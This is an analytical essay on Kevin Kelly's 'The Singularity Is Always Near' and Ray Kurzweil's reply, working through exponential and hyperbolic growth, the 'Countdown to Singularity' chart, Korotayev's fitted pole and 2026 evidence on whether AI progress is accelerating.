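# Kevin Kelly's "The Singularity Is Always Near" and its argument against Ray Kurzweil

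## Kurzweil's book, Kelly's essay and the meanings of "singularity"

"The Singularity Is Always Near" is a short essay that Kevin Kelly, an American writer and magazine editor, posted on his blog The Technium in early 2006. It argues against Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, published the previous September, which forecast that accelerating technology would transform human life beyond recognition by about 2045. Kelly argues that the singularity is always near but never arrives, because an exponential curve looks about to shoot straight up from any point on it. Someone charting progress in 1800, or when radio was invented, would also have concluded that the singularity was just ahead.

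Kelly helped launch the technology magazine *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until January 1999, according to his biography on Edge, a website of essays by scientists and writers. In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (2007), he uses "technium", a word he coined, for technology as one whole system. Kurzweil is an inventor and computer scientist. In the 1970s he decided that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he took up forecasting and began to model how fast electronics, memory and processors were improving.

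Kelly agrees with Kurzweil that technology is accelerating, and he also expects a real shift to some new level of organization. But he denies that the acceleration leads up to an event that anyone could date.

### What Kurzweil claimed

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which evolution, and technology as its continuation, use the products of each stage to build the next, so progress compounds. He says that the rate at which engineers replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade, and that the power of information technologies, measured by price-performance, speed or capacity, doubles about every year. He adds that this growth is itself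 speeding up, because cheaper technology attracts more research money.

Kurzweil derives his most quoted figure from the ten-year doubling: the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic works if one counts each decade at its final rate, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. A smooth doubling gives about 14,800. The difference hardly matters to the argument, but it shows how loosely he handles the sums.

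Kurzweil based his dates on forecasts about computing. He expected supercomputers to match the hardware of a human brain by 2010 and personal computers to do so by 2020, with good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, by conversing indistinguishably from a person, by 2029. Kelly describes the method as a very crude comparison of neurons with transistors. Kurzweil objected in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that he had made four separate estimates of the computation a brain needs, all between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and had treated the software as a separate problem.

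Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, sixteen years after he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence. Kelly's essay gives the date as "about 2040". The gap makes sense on Kurzweil's assumptions. One machine as intelligent as a person would not transform the world, but machine intelligence that doubles every year grows about 65,000-fold in sixteen years, while biological intelligence stays the same.

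### Exponential growth and the charts that show it

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, so it always takes the same time to double. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives two examples in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on a Princeton University blog. A bank account at 1 percent interest doubles in about 70 years, and computer power that doubles every 18 months grows by about 60 percent a year. Felten argues that exponential growth is ordinary. Computers are remarkable for how short their doubling time has been, and for how long it has stayed that short.

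A quantity that starts at 1 in 2000 and doubles every decade reaches 32 in 2050, 512 in 2090 and 1,024 in 2100. On a chart with a linear vertical axis, where equal steps upward add equal amounts, it stays in the bottom 3 percent or so of the chart for the first fifty years and climbs half the chart's height in the last ten. The curve appears to have a corner where it goes from flat to steep. On a logarithmic axis, equal steps upward multiply by the same factor, so the rise from 1 to 2 is as tall as the rise from 512 to 1,024, and the same data form a straight line with no corner.

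Kurzweil calls the apparent corner in an exponential curve the "knee of the curve", the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable, and he wrote in 2005 that technology was just reaching it. Kelly's best-known objection starts from the fact that the corner disappears when the chart's vertical axis is logarithmic. A log-log plot makes the time axis logarithmic as well. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", a plot of this type, became the subject of a separate dispute.

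### Three things the word can mean

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The relevant kind here is a pole, a finite date at which a formula's value goes to infinity. Kurzweil illustrates it with y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. Exponential growth never does this, because its value at any given date is finite, however steep the curve. Felten explains that for growth to reach infinity on a particular date, the doubling time has to keep shrinking toward zero. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on. The intervals add up to twenty years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year twenty, and the formula has no value at year twenty. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect this of machine intelligence. Kurzweil does not predict it either; he says in the book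 that growth rates will stay finite.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term, used it differently. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argues that technology will soon produce minds greater than human ones, and that we will then have to discard our old models of the world. Forecasters can extrapolate what people will invent, but not what a much greater intelligence will invent. Vinge's closest comparison is the rise of humankind, which no animal could have forecast. He reports that science-fiction writers were already running into "an opaque wall across the future". He says he would be surprised if greater-than-human minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

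Vinge did expect a runaway, but he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and a limit on prediction does not require an infinity. He made this explicit in the slides for his conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, given in the month Kurzweil's book appeared. They describe a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

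Kurzweil's singularity is a period of transformation with a rough date and no clear boundaries. Vinge's slides list Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might still argue about. Kurzweil does borrow the idea of a limit on foresight, which he compares to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see. He applies the idea less strictly than Vinge does. He thinks seeing past the horizon is hard but possible, and much of his book describes what lies there.

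However, Kurzweil did not keep these ideas carefully apart. He disclaims infinity in the same chapter where he calls the singularity the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". That phrase describes the shape of a curve, and a reader who takes it at face value has good reason to reply as Kelly did.

Kelly mixes the ideas up differently, by treating a black hole's event horizon as its singularity. His essay opens by saying that "singularity" comes from physics and names a threshold in a black hole past which nothing, not even information, can escape. That threshold is the event horizon. In physics, the singularity is the point at the center, where density in theory becomes infinite. The horizon is a surface of finite size some way out from the center, and the forces there are also finite. Kelly then calls the crossing a "disruption on the way to infinity", which merges the horizon with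 the center.

A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News pointed out the slip when the essay resurfaced in 2026, adding that mathematicians used the word long before anyone talked about black holes, which Vinge's 1993 paper does not mention. Kelly's derivation has some basis, since Vinge's 2005 slides give both physics and mathematics as sources for the term. But the mix-up weakens Kelly's case against the mathematical singularity, because he argues against an infinity and Kurzweil could answer that he had only ever meant the horizon.

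### Kelly's four objections

Kelly thinks the idea captures something true about technological change and rests on too many assumptions. He takes on four of them:

1. Immortality: superhuman AI would not ensure that anyone lives forever.
2. Building smarter minds: people can imagine an intelligence greater than their own, but they may be unable to make one, let alone one that can make the next.
3. The curve: the mathematical singularity is an illusion, because exponential growth seems about to reach infinity at whatever date the chart ends.
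4. The view from inside: nobody living through a transition of this kind can perceive it, and the break shows only in retrospect.

Kelly calls the view from inside his most important point, and a commenter on the blog Snarkmarket agreed, under a post titled *The Perpetual History of Covert Wonder*. But the argument about the curve is the one that became famous. It gave the essay its title, and Kurzweil began his reply by addressing it.

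### Immortality and the Rapture

The immortality objection is the least substantial of the four. Kelly says believers expect that anyone who survives until 2040 need never die, because people will be able to download their minds, move them or have a superintelligence repair them forever. He answers that a self may not be portable, that people may not want the new bodies, and that intelligence alone may not defeat death quickly.

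These doubts are fair, but they only partly address what Kurzweil wrote. The book says people will live as long as they want, which Kurzweil notes is subtly different from living forever. He also does not think longer life must wait for superhuman AI. In *Reinventing humanity*, an article from the same month as Kelly's essay, he expects radical life extension to come from reprogramming biology, a revolution he thought had already begun. But Kelly did not invent the slogan, since an earlier book that Kurzweil wrote with the physician Terry Grossman is subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. The rest of the dispute does not depend on whether people will live forever, because technology could transform the world while people still died, and medicine could end aging without a singularity.

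Kelly also compares the singularity with the Rapture, the moment in some Christian teaching when Jesus returns and lifts believers into heaven without their dying. Believers in each expect repaired bodies and enlarged minds, and expect them soon. He says that some critics call the singularity "the Spike" to hint at the likeness. If so, they took the word from a writer friendlier to the idea. The Australian scholar Damien Broderick gave the title *The Spike* to two books on accelerating technology, and Kurzweil thanks him for checking parts of his manuscript. Vinge had made a similar joke in his slides, which give "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", followed by a smiley, as another meaning of the term.

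The religious comparison is a reason for suspicion, because people judge badly when they want something to be true. One Hacker News commenter noticed that Kurzweil, who was twelve in 1960 and would be about 97 in 2045, always seems to predict immortality within his own lifetime. But a hope can resemble a religious one and still rest on good evidence. Kurzweil also gives intermediate dates that can turn out wrong, and he does not promise a happy ending, since he warns that the same technology will amplify our destructive inclinations. His reply to Kelly doesn't address immortality or the Rapture.

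### The order of the exchange

The blogger Kevin Drum complained about the charts before Kelly did, in *The Singularity* (2005), published on 21 September 2005 on the website of the Washington Monthly, a political magazine. Drum thought Kurzweil was right about nearly everything, but got an absurd result when he extended the "Countdown to Singularity" chart to the present day. Kurzweil emailed a response, which Drum added to the post. Kelly reproduces Drum's extended chart in his essay but does not mention Kurzweil's response. The exact day Kelly posted the essay is uncertain, but the file name of one of its charts, 200602141919, looks like a time stamp for the evening of 14 February 2006. In his reply to Kelly, dated 3 May 2006, Kurzweil repeats what he had told Drum, agrees that exponential growth is smooth, and denies that infinity was ever part of the claim.

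Twenty years later Kelly republished the essay on The Technium and in his Substack newsletter, and the Hacker News discussion followed. The text is almost the same as in an older copy from The Technium, apart from a new note at the top. The note says that people still believe they are living through a technological singularity, and that this is "an ongoing illusion". Under the Substack version, a reader objected that the real question had always been whether the rules by which a society coordinates could change abruptly while the underlying trend stayed smooth, not how fast growth was. Kelly conceded the point. He wrote that the older idea of a singularity was about a phase transition, like the horizon of a black hole, and that people had since confused it with an intelligence explosion. "I plead guilty to using that same conflation," he wrote. He added that such a transition could come any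 day now.

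## Why no point on an exponential curve is special, and whether that refutes Kurzweil

Kelly's objection about the curve comes down to a short argument:

1. Technology grows exponentially, and has done so since the beginning of the cosmos. Kelly takes this from Kurzweil's charts.
2. An exponential curve has the same shape wherever the chart happens to stop.
3. The near-vertical rise at the right-hand edge therefore comes from the choice of end date, and any other end date would produce it too.
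4. If the singularity is that near-vertical rise, it is a "phantom", equally near at every moment in history.

Kelly himself makes the last step conditional. In an essay on his blog, The Technium, he works out what follows if the singularity is the near-vertical part of an exponential curve on a chart with linear scales. He is right under that definition, and the proof takes one line.

### The same picture from every date

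Let f(t) be the level of technology at time t, and T the doubling time, so that f(t) = 2<sup>t/T</sup>. Then for a wait of s years:

f(t + s) = 2<sup>(t + s)/T</sup> = 2<sup>s/T</sup> · f(t)

If a quantity doubles every T years, waiting s years multiplies every value on its curve by 2<sup>s/T</sup>. Scaling the vertical axis so that the highest value reaches the top of the chart cancels this factor. A thirty-year chart ending in 2036 therefore has the same curve as one ending in 2006, with different dates along the bottom.

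If a quantity doubles every year, its level five years before the end of a chart is 1/32 of its final level, whether the chart ends in 1800 or 3006. If the chart is extended by ten years, the old peak is only 1/1,024 as high as the new one, or about a fifth of a millimeter on a chart 20 cm tall.

Kelly later added a picture to the essay to illustrate this, assembled from images by Philip Winston, who had written a post called "The Singularity is Always Steep". In the first panel, the curve looks vertical thirty years out. Each of the following panels adds ten years, and the part that looked vertical before now looks flat, while a new steep rise appears at the edge. The last panel has a logarithmic axis, on which the curve is a straight line.

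Kelly makes two small errors that don't affect his main point. He concludes from the straight line that every point on the curve is a singularity, when it would be more accurate to say that no point is. He also writes that the slope at the chart's end is infinite, but it is finite. The tangent at the end of an exponential always meets the baseline about 1.44 doubling times earlier, so on a square thirty-year chart with yearly doubling, it rises at an angle of about 87 degrees.

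The same reasoning shows that the "knee of the curve", the place where an exponential seems to turn upward, is not a special point. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis observes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the knee moves into the future as one increases the vertical scale. With yearly doubling, raising the top of the axis from a thousand to a million moves the knee about ten years to the right, though nothing about the technology has changed.

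Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, because the same growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. This matters little for transistors, which people can count. But nobody has a natural unit of intelligence, so anyone who claims it will "explode" needs to explain what units they are using.

### Kurzweil's reply: a horizon and a threshold

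Kurzweil accepted nearly all of this, but said his metaphor was the event horizon, not the center of the black hole. He said seeing past the horizon is hard but not impossible, because radiation from it may carry information about the interior, as Stephen Hawking had recently conceded. He added that people can use their intelligence to infer what is inside even if they cannot see it.

Comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon does not by itself answer Kelly. Suppose people can foresee the effects of a thousandfold improvement in technology and nothing beyond it. If technology improves twofold each year, the limit of their foresight is always ten years away, so they never reach it. This is what Kelly means when he calls the singularity a "traveling mirage". A black hole's horizon stays in place, so the comparison works only if something about the future is fixed too.

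An exponential curve has no special point, but a particular level on it can matter because of the size of what the technology acts on. Kurzweil's better reply to Kelly uses the example of the Arpanet, the research network that grew into the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20, 40 and 80 million. Both stretches are three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic chart. But the later one changed the world, because 80 million machines, unlike 80,000, is a lot in a world of several billion people.

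Suppose the effects become transformative at a fixed level, a billion times higher than the level in 2005. A billion is about 2<sup>30</sup>, so the threshold is 30 doublings away, and yearly doubling reaches it in 2035. By 2015 the level has risen 1,024-fold and 20 doublings remain, so the date is still 2035. The threshold's date stays fixed as it gets closer, unlike the wall in Winston's picture, which moves every time someone extends the chart.

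Kurzweil derives his dates from estimates of how much computation a brain needs and how fast computers improve. Those estimates can be right or wrong whatever the curve looks like, so Kelly's argument does not refute them. It does refute the method of choosing a date by finding where a chart turns upward, and Kurzweil invites that mistake when he describes a knee in the curve and a near-vertical phase.

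Changing the threshold also moves the forecast date relatively little. Kurzweil's highest estimate of the brain's computing power is a hundred times his lowest, but a factor of a hundred is fewer than seven doublings. The date depends much more on the doubling time. If that is two years instead of one, the 30 doublings take until 2065.

### Which level matters

After his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil still needs to say which level of computing power would bring the transformation, and why. Matching one brain is a clear target, but he expects the transformation later than that. He tells Kelly that by the 2040s computers will be billions of times more powerful than a brain simulation needs. He doesn't explain in the reply why the change should come at billions rather than thousands or trillions.

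The threshold that matters may lie in the demand for computation rather than in the level of computing power. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) took Moore's law as given, with a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, and asked how it would affect the economy. He thought the effect depended on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is how strongly people respond to lower prices by using more of it. If the elasticity is above one, spending on computing rises as computing gets cheaper, and digital technology takes over one sector after another, speeding each up to the computer industry's pace. Quiggin's example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent around 1990. If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes nearly free, its contribution to growth shrinks to nothing, and the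 rest of the economy carries on as usual.

With the same computing curve in both cases, a few years of growth at 70 percent would make most current economic calculations irrelevant in one, while a thousandfold improvement would mostly give people the same services for less in the other. Quiggin guessed in 2005 that the elasticity was a bit above one. He also suggested that many problems may be like weather forecasting, where steady improvement in performance requires exponential growth in computation. If so, Kurzweil's exponential would produce only linear progress in what people want from computers.

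### Whether the growth lasts long enough

A threshold 30 doublings away doesn't matter if growth stops after five. Kurzweil concedes this to Kelly, saying that before extending a trend one has to check that new technical approaches are available and "will not saturate". He says this is why he discusses those approaches at length in the book.

Modis thinks they will saturate, and soon. His model is the logistic or S-curve:

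X(t) = M / (1 + e<sup>−α(t − t₀)</sup>)

Here M is the final ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room left. Early on, there is so much room that the curve is almost exactly exponential. When the curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent too high, which Modis thinks most readers would accept as a clear difference. The ceiling is then only about seven times the current level.

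He then makes a bolder claim about Kurzweil's knee, which he takes to be the moment when growth starts to have a serious impact on society. He says this cannot happen below about 10 percent of the ceiling, much as a seedling under a tenth of a tree's final height can still be eaten by rabbits. He puts the knee at 7 percent of the ceiling for American oil production (in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all the horses), 8 percent for world population, and about 12.5 percent for transistor counts. A technology that has begun to matter would then have at most a factor of 14 left to grow, far less than a factor of a billion.

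That would refute Kurzweil if it were a law, but Modis chose the knees himself, knowing the fitted ceilings, and for transistors he assumed the ceiling by allowing three more generations of chips. His method has also failed badly at least once. He used a similar fit to forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, though he allowed that it would eventually go higher. By the 2020s, most of the world's people were online.

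Modis has a stronger answer to Kurzweil's main defense. Kurzweil says that when one technology levels off another replaces it, so a chain of small S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. Modis replies that the chain has its own S-shaped envelope, which also levels off. That seems right in principle, but it doesn't establish when the leveling off will happen. At 1 percent of the ceiling, an S-curve and its matching exponential differ by only about 1 percent, so noisy data from that stage fit both. Kevin Kenny, commenting on Felten's post at Princeton CITP, likewise said that nobody can predict the bend from the curve until they have nearly reached it. Any estimate of the ceiling has to come from physics or engineering, and the smoothness of past growth is no evidence either way.

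### Growth faster than exponential

So far the premise has been that progress is exponential. When the essay resurfaced in 2026, one reader objected that this premise made the argument a bit of a straw man. The reader wrote that growth rates rise over time in mathematical models of a technological singularity and also in long-run economic history, where the rate at least jumped when farming and then industry arrived.

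The simplest curve with a rising rate and a pole is the hyperbola:

y = C / (t* − t)

Here t* is the date of the pole, where the value becomes infinite. The value doubles whenever the time remaining until t* halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kelly's proof fails for this curve because waiting s years does not multiply every value by the same number. Anyone who measures two successive doublings can calculate t*, and will get the same date whenever they measure. On a logarithmic axis, a hyperbola is still curved and still rises without limit as it approaches t*.

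A curve of this kind arises when the growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, for example if better technology speeds up research in proportion to how good it is. No physical quantity can reach infinity, so some limit has to break the pattern before t*. The reader who raised the objection agreed, but added that growth could look hyperbolic through many orders of magnitude first.

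A double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, falls between an exponential and a hyperbola. If technology doubles once a year now, twice a year in ten years and four times a year in twenty, then after a century it doubles 1,024 times a year, or about once every eight and a half hours. That would surely count as a singularity for any human trying to keep up. But the level of technology is still finite at every date, so the curve has no pole.

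The double exponential matters because Kurzweil's book says that exponential growth is itself speeding up. Kelly's proof does not cover that claim directly, but the same argument applies to the growth rate. On a logarithmic chart, a double exponential looks like an ordinary exponential, with a corner that moves whenever someone extends the axis. A critic could therefore say that the *rate* of progress is always about to take off. The answer would again be a threshold, this time a fixed human one, because people have a new kind of problem once the doubling time is shorter than a school career or a parliamentary term.

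Felten wrote that virtually nothing grows this way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that almost every long-run measure of human output has. He said population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. At those rates, the doubling time falls from about 69,000 years to 70. Christiano accepted that economic output has grown only roughly exponentially since 1950, and that growth rates cannot rise forever. But he thought most people would call growth of 10 or 100 percent a year a singularity, and neither rate requires a pole.

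The straw-man charge is about half fair. Kelly was answering a book full of exponential charts, and Kurzweil defended ordinary exponential growth in his reply. But the history is not clear evidence of a hyperbola. A series of leaps, with steady exponential growth between them, can also produce a rising growth rate over the long run without becoming infinite at a finite date.

### Measuring the rate in 2026

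The most direct test of the constant-rate premise for AI itself is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The group fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines predicted these three best, with one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the form of the growth. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

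METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, made a larger claim in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included.

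Later that month OpenAI's data showed an even sharper bend. OpenAI had published the pretraining loss of 13 models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This does not mean that AI became seven times better each year. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Loss also can't fall below zero, so its decline can't go to infinity as a curve does at a mathematical singularity.

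These results count against the premise that AI progresses at a constant rate, but they are not evidence of a hyperbola, because a rate can rise for other reasons. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research then arrived all at once. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's benchmark progress sped up roughly twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did much the same in late 2025, with about linear progress before and after each speed-up. If Anthropic's speed-up came only from adopting what OpenAI had already done, then Kelly's argument applies again on the new, steeper line.

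Even a growth rate that rises every year need not involve feedback. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold, annualized, in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising, which can raise the combined rate even if neither company speeds up. For example, if one company starts at 9 and triples every year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.9-fold and 8.6-fold, approaching tenfold but never exceeding it.

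Poles are also hard to find in real data. In February 2026, in the half-joking *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Cam Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five series: scores on a knowledge test, the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behavior in AI. A hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost a straight line, and straight lines fit noisy data well, so for most series the best date for the pole was the latest one Pedersen allowed the program to try. Only the count of papers had a best fit at a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. The share of code had just two data points, which a hyperbola can always fit perfectly. Pedersen concludes from these fits that the machines were improving steadily while excitement about them was growing hyperbolically.

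Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a serious case that the feedback has started. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers far more, perhaps tenfold, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not multiplied. Faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up again, and she says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But she also says faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

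A hyperbola would require the rate to double again, and then again in half the time. In nostalgebraist's reading, each company has shown one jump so far, and one jump could fit a hyperbola, a double exponential, or a plain exponential with a shorter doubling time.

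## The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kelly illustrates his argument about the curve with "Countdown to Singularity", a chart from page 17 of Kurzweil's book. The chart is a poor choice because it does not show exponential growth, and this affects Kelly's claim that someone in 1800 would have seen a singularity coming.

The chart plots turning points in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Agriculture began about 11,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, so agriculture belongs at 11,000 on the horizontal axis and 6,000 on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so four billion years fit on one page. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps that shrink from billions of years to a decade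 or so.

On the book's website, *Chart Countdown to Singularity* lists Kurzweil's sources. Most are papers on fossils and early humans, but they also include a general encyclopedia and a computer museum's timeline for recent inventions. Kurzweil does not explain there how he chose the events.

### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's two replies

In his Washington Monthly post, Drum complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the month before his post and found that major, paradigm-breaking inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart, which they plainly were not. If the line was right, he wrote, the singularity should be imminent, not forty years away.

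The figure of a week depends on where Drum stopped. On charts like this one, the wait between an event and the next is roughly half the first event's age. An event a month old should have a successor within a couple of weeks, and an event a day old within about twelve hours. The gap shrinks to nothing at whatever date the chart's maker treats as the present. Kelly saw this and concluded that the chart would have looked the same at almost any time. He wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

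Kurzweil told Drum by email that extending a log-log plot is not valid because a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He said a trend can be extended if it is a straight line on a chart with a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, but only if the growth will not saturate.

He is right that the line cannot be extended into the future. Each equal step along the axis divides the time before the present by ten, from 100 years to 10 years, then one year, then five weeks, so no number of steps reaches the present. But Drum extended the line over thirty years that had already happened, and over those years it was wrong. A better answer would have been that there is no reason for the line to stay straight so close to the present.

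Kurzweil's rule also means the chart contains no forecast. Page 18 shows the same data on a linear time axis, where the points do not form a straight line. Kurzweil accepted this and told Kelly that the graphs were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated. For forecasting, he pointed Drum to a different chart, which shows how long the public took to adopt communication technologies from the telephone to the cell phone.

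### Kelly's slip about straight lines

Kelly writes that a log-log graph has exponential growth built into its axes, so that the takeoff becomes a perfectly straight line. That is true when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A straight line on a log-log plot is a power law:

y = k · x<sup>p</sup>

Here, multiplying x by ten always multiplies y by the same factor.

Kelly's statement that *any* log-log graph shows a singularity at time zero is wrong for exponential growth, the case his essay is about. If the gap between major inventions halves every century and is ten years today, change is exponential, and the gap was 10.7 years a decade ago, 20 years a century ago and 10,240 years a millennium ago. On a log-log plot, these points form a curve that levels off at ten years as it nears the present, so the plot shows no singularity there.

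It is right for a straight line that slopes down toward the present, like the one in Kurzweil's chart. But drawing that line all the way amounts to assuming a pole at the date the years are counted from. The version Kelly republished on The Technium repeats the mistake.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Kurzweil's book has a second log-log chart on page 20, called "Canonical Milestones". Its 27 events come from Modis, the forecaster who thinks growth is about to saturate. Modis published his dates, so others can check the arithmetic. Andrey Korotayev, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, checked it in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) and returned to it in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*.

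Korotayev turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 50 years became one-fiftieth of a major shift per year. He then looked for the power law, and the end date, that fitted the rates best. With the exponent rounded from 1.003 to 1, the result was:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This is a hyperbola with its pole in 2029. It gives about one major shift per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. At each milestone, the wait until the next is a little under half the time left until 2029.

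An exponential cannot fit these data. The rate rises from one shift in 6 billion years at the start of the list to one in 45 years at the end, which is about 27 doublings. Exponential growth would spread these doublings evenly over the ten billion years, about one every 370 million years, but more than 20 of them fall in the last 210 million years. Korotayev is puzzled that Kurzweil illustrated a mathematical singularity with y = 1/x but did not notice that his own milestones follow the same curve.

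The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean that the formula accounts for all the variation in the data, but the list covers such a huge range of time that large errors barely affect the score. For example, Modis puts 1.65 million years between the first stone tools and the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, while the formula gives 1.07 million. He puts 71 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, while the formula gives 102 million.

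The date of the pole is also less certain than the R² suggests. Modis counts his ages back from 2000, so a pole in 2029 adds 29 years to each of them. This increases the age of the wheel by 0.6 percent and the age of the transistor by 58 percent. Whether the pole falls in 2000, 2029 or 2060 therefore depends almost entirely on the last few events, which are also the hardest to judge.

### A pole that marks the end of acceleration

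Korotayev thinks the pole in 2029 marks roughly where the long acceleration gives way to a slowdown. He does not expect the rate of change to become infinite then, or even to rise by several orders of magnitude. He bases this on what happened to world population.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* that fitted world population from AD 1 to 1958. It was a hyperbola with its pole at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, and they put that date in the title of their article, after the word "Doomsday". Korotayev uses a slightly simplified version, with population in millions:

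N = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

It gives 3.2 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. For 2000 it gives 8 billion, when there were about 6.1 billion, and for 2020 it gives 31 billion, when there were about 7.8 billion. Population began to diverge from the curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the date at which the curve goes to infinity. On that date, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

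Korotayev thinks the acceleration of the milestones also ended a few decades before the pole. He suggests that more people meant more inventors, whose inventions let the world feed still more people. If this loop drove the acceleration, it should have weakened when population growth slowed. This is a reasonable account of the last ten thousand years, but it cannot explain why the same curve fits the interval between the first complex cells and the first sponges, long before humans existed.

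Milestones since the list ended offer a rough check on Korotayev's hyperbolic formula. Modis's last entry, for the internet and the human genome, dates from 1995. The formula puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with the gaps then shrinking to nothing by 2029. Modis's *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, eleven years later than the formula predicts. Modis had forecast 2033, using a bell-shaped curve on which change slows down, so he was wrong by about as much in the other direction. A defender of the hyperbola could instead count deep learning's 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, since it is nearly always possible to find a milestone that fits a predicted date.

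Korotayev's reading of the date has also varied. In an interview with IQ.HSE, his university's research magazine, he called global acceleration a thing of the past and discussed a study he co-wrote that put the singularity in 2106. Then Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) wrote in a Russian Academy of Sciences journal that human-level AI was almost certain to arrive by 2027–2029 and start an era of technological singularity.

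### What Franklin would have seen

Franklin died in 1790, but the example works with any well-read person alive in 1800. Redrawing the milestone chart for 1800 means subtracting about 200 years from the age of every event, which moves the printing press a long way but does not visibly move the dinosaurs.

An event *a* years before 1800 happened *a* + 229 years before 2029, so Korotayev's formula gives an expected wait of (*a* + 229) / 2.054 years for the next one. If the line ran straight to a singularity in 1800, as Kelly supposes, the wait would be *a* / 2.054 years.

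| Years before 1800 | Gap with the pole in 2029 (years) | Gap on a straight line to 1800 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 48,800 | 48,700 |
| 1,000 | 598 | 487 |
| 100 | 160 | 49 |
| 10 | 116 | 5 |

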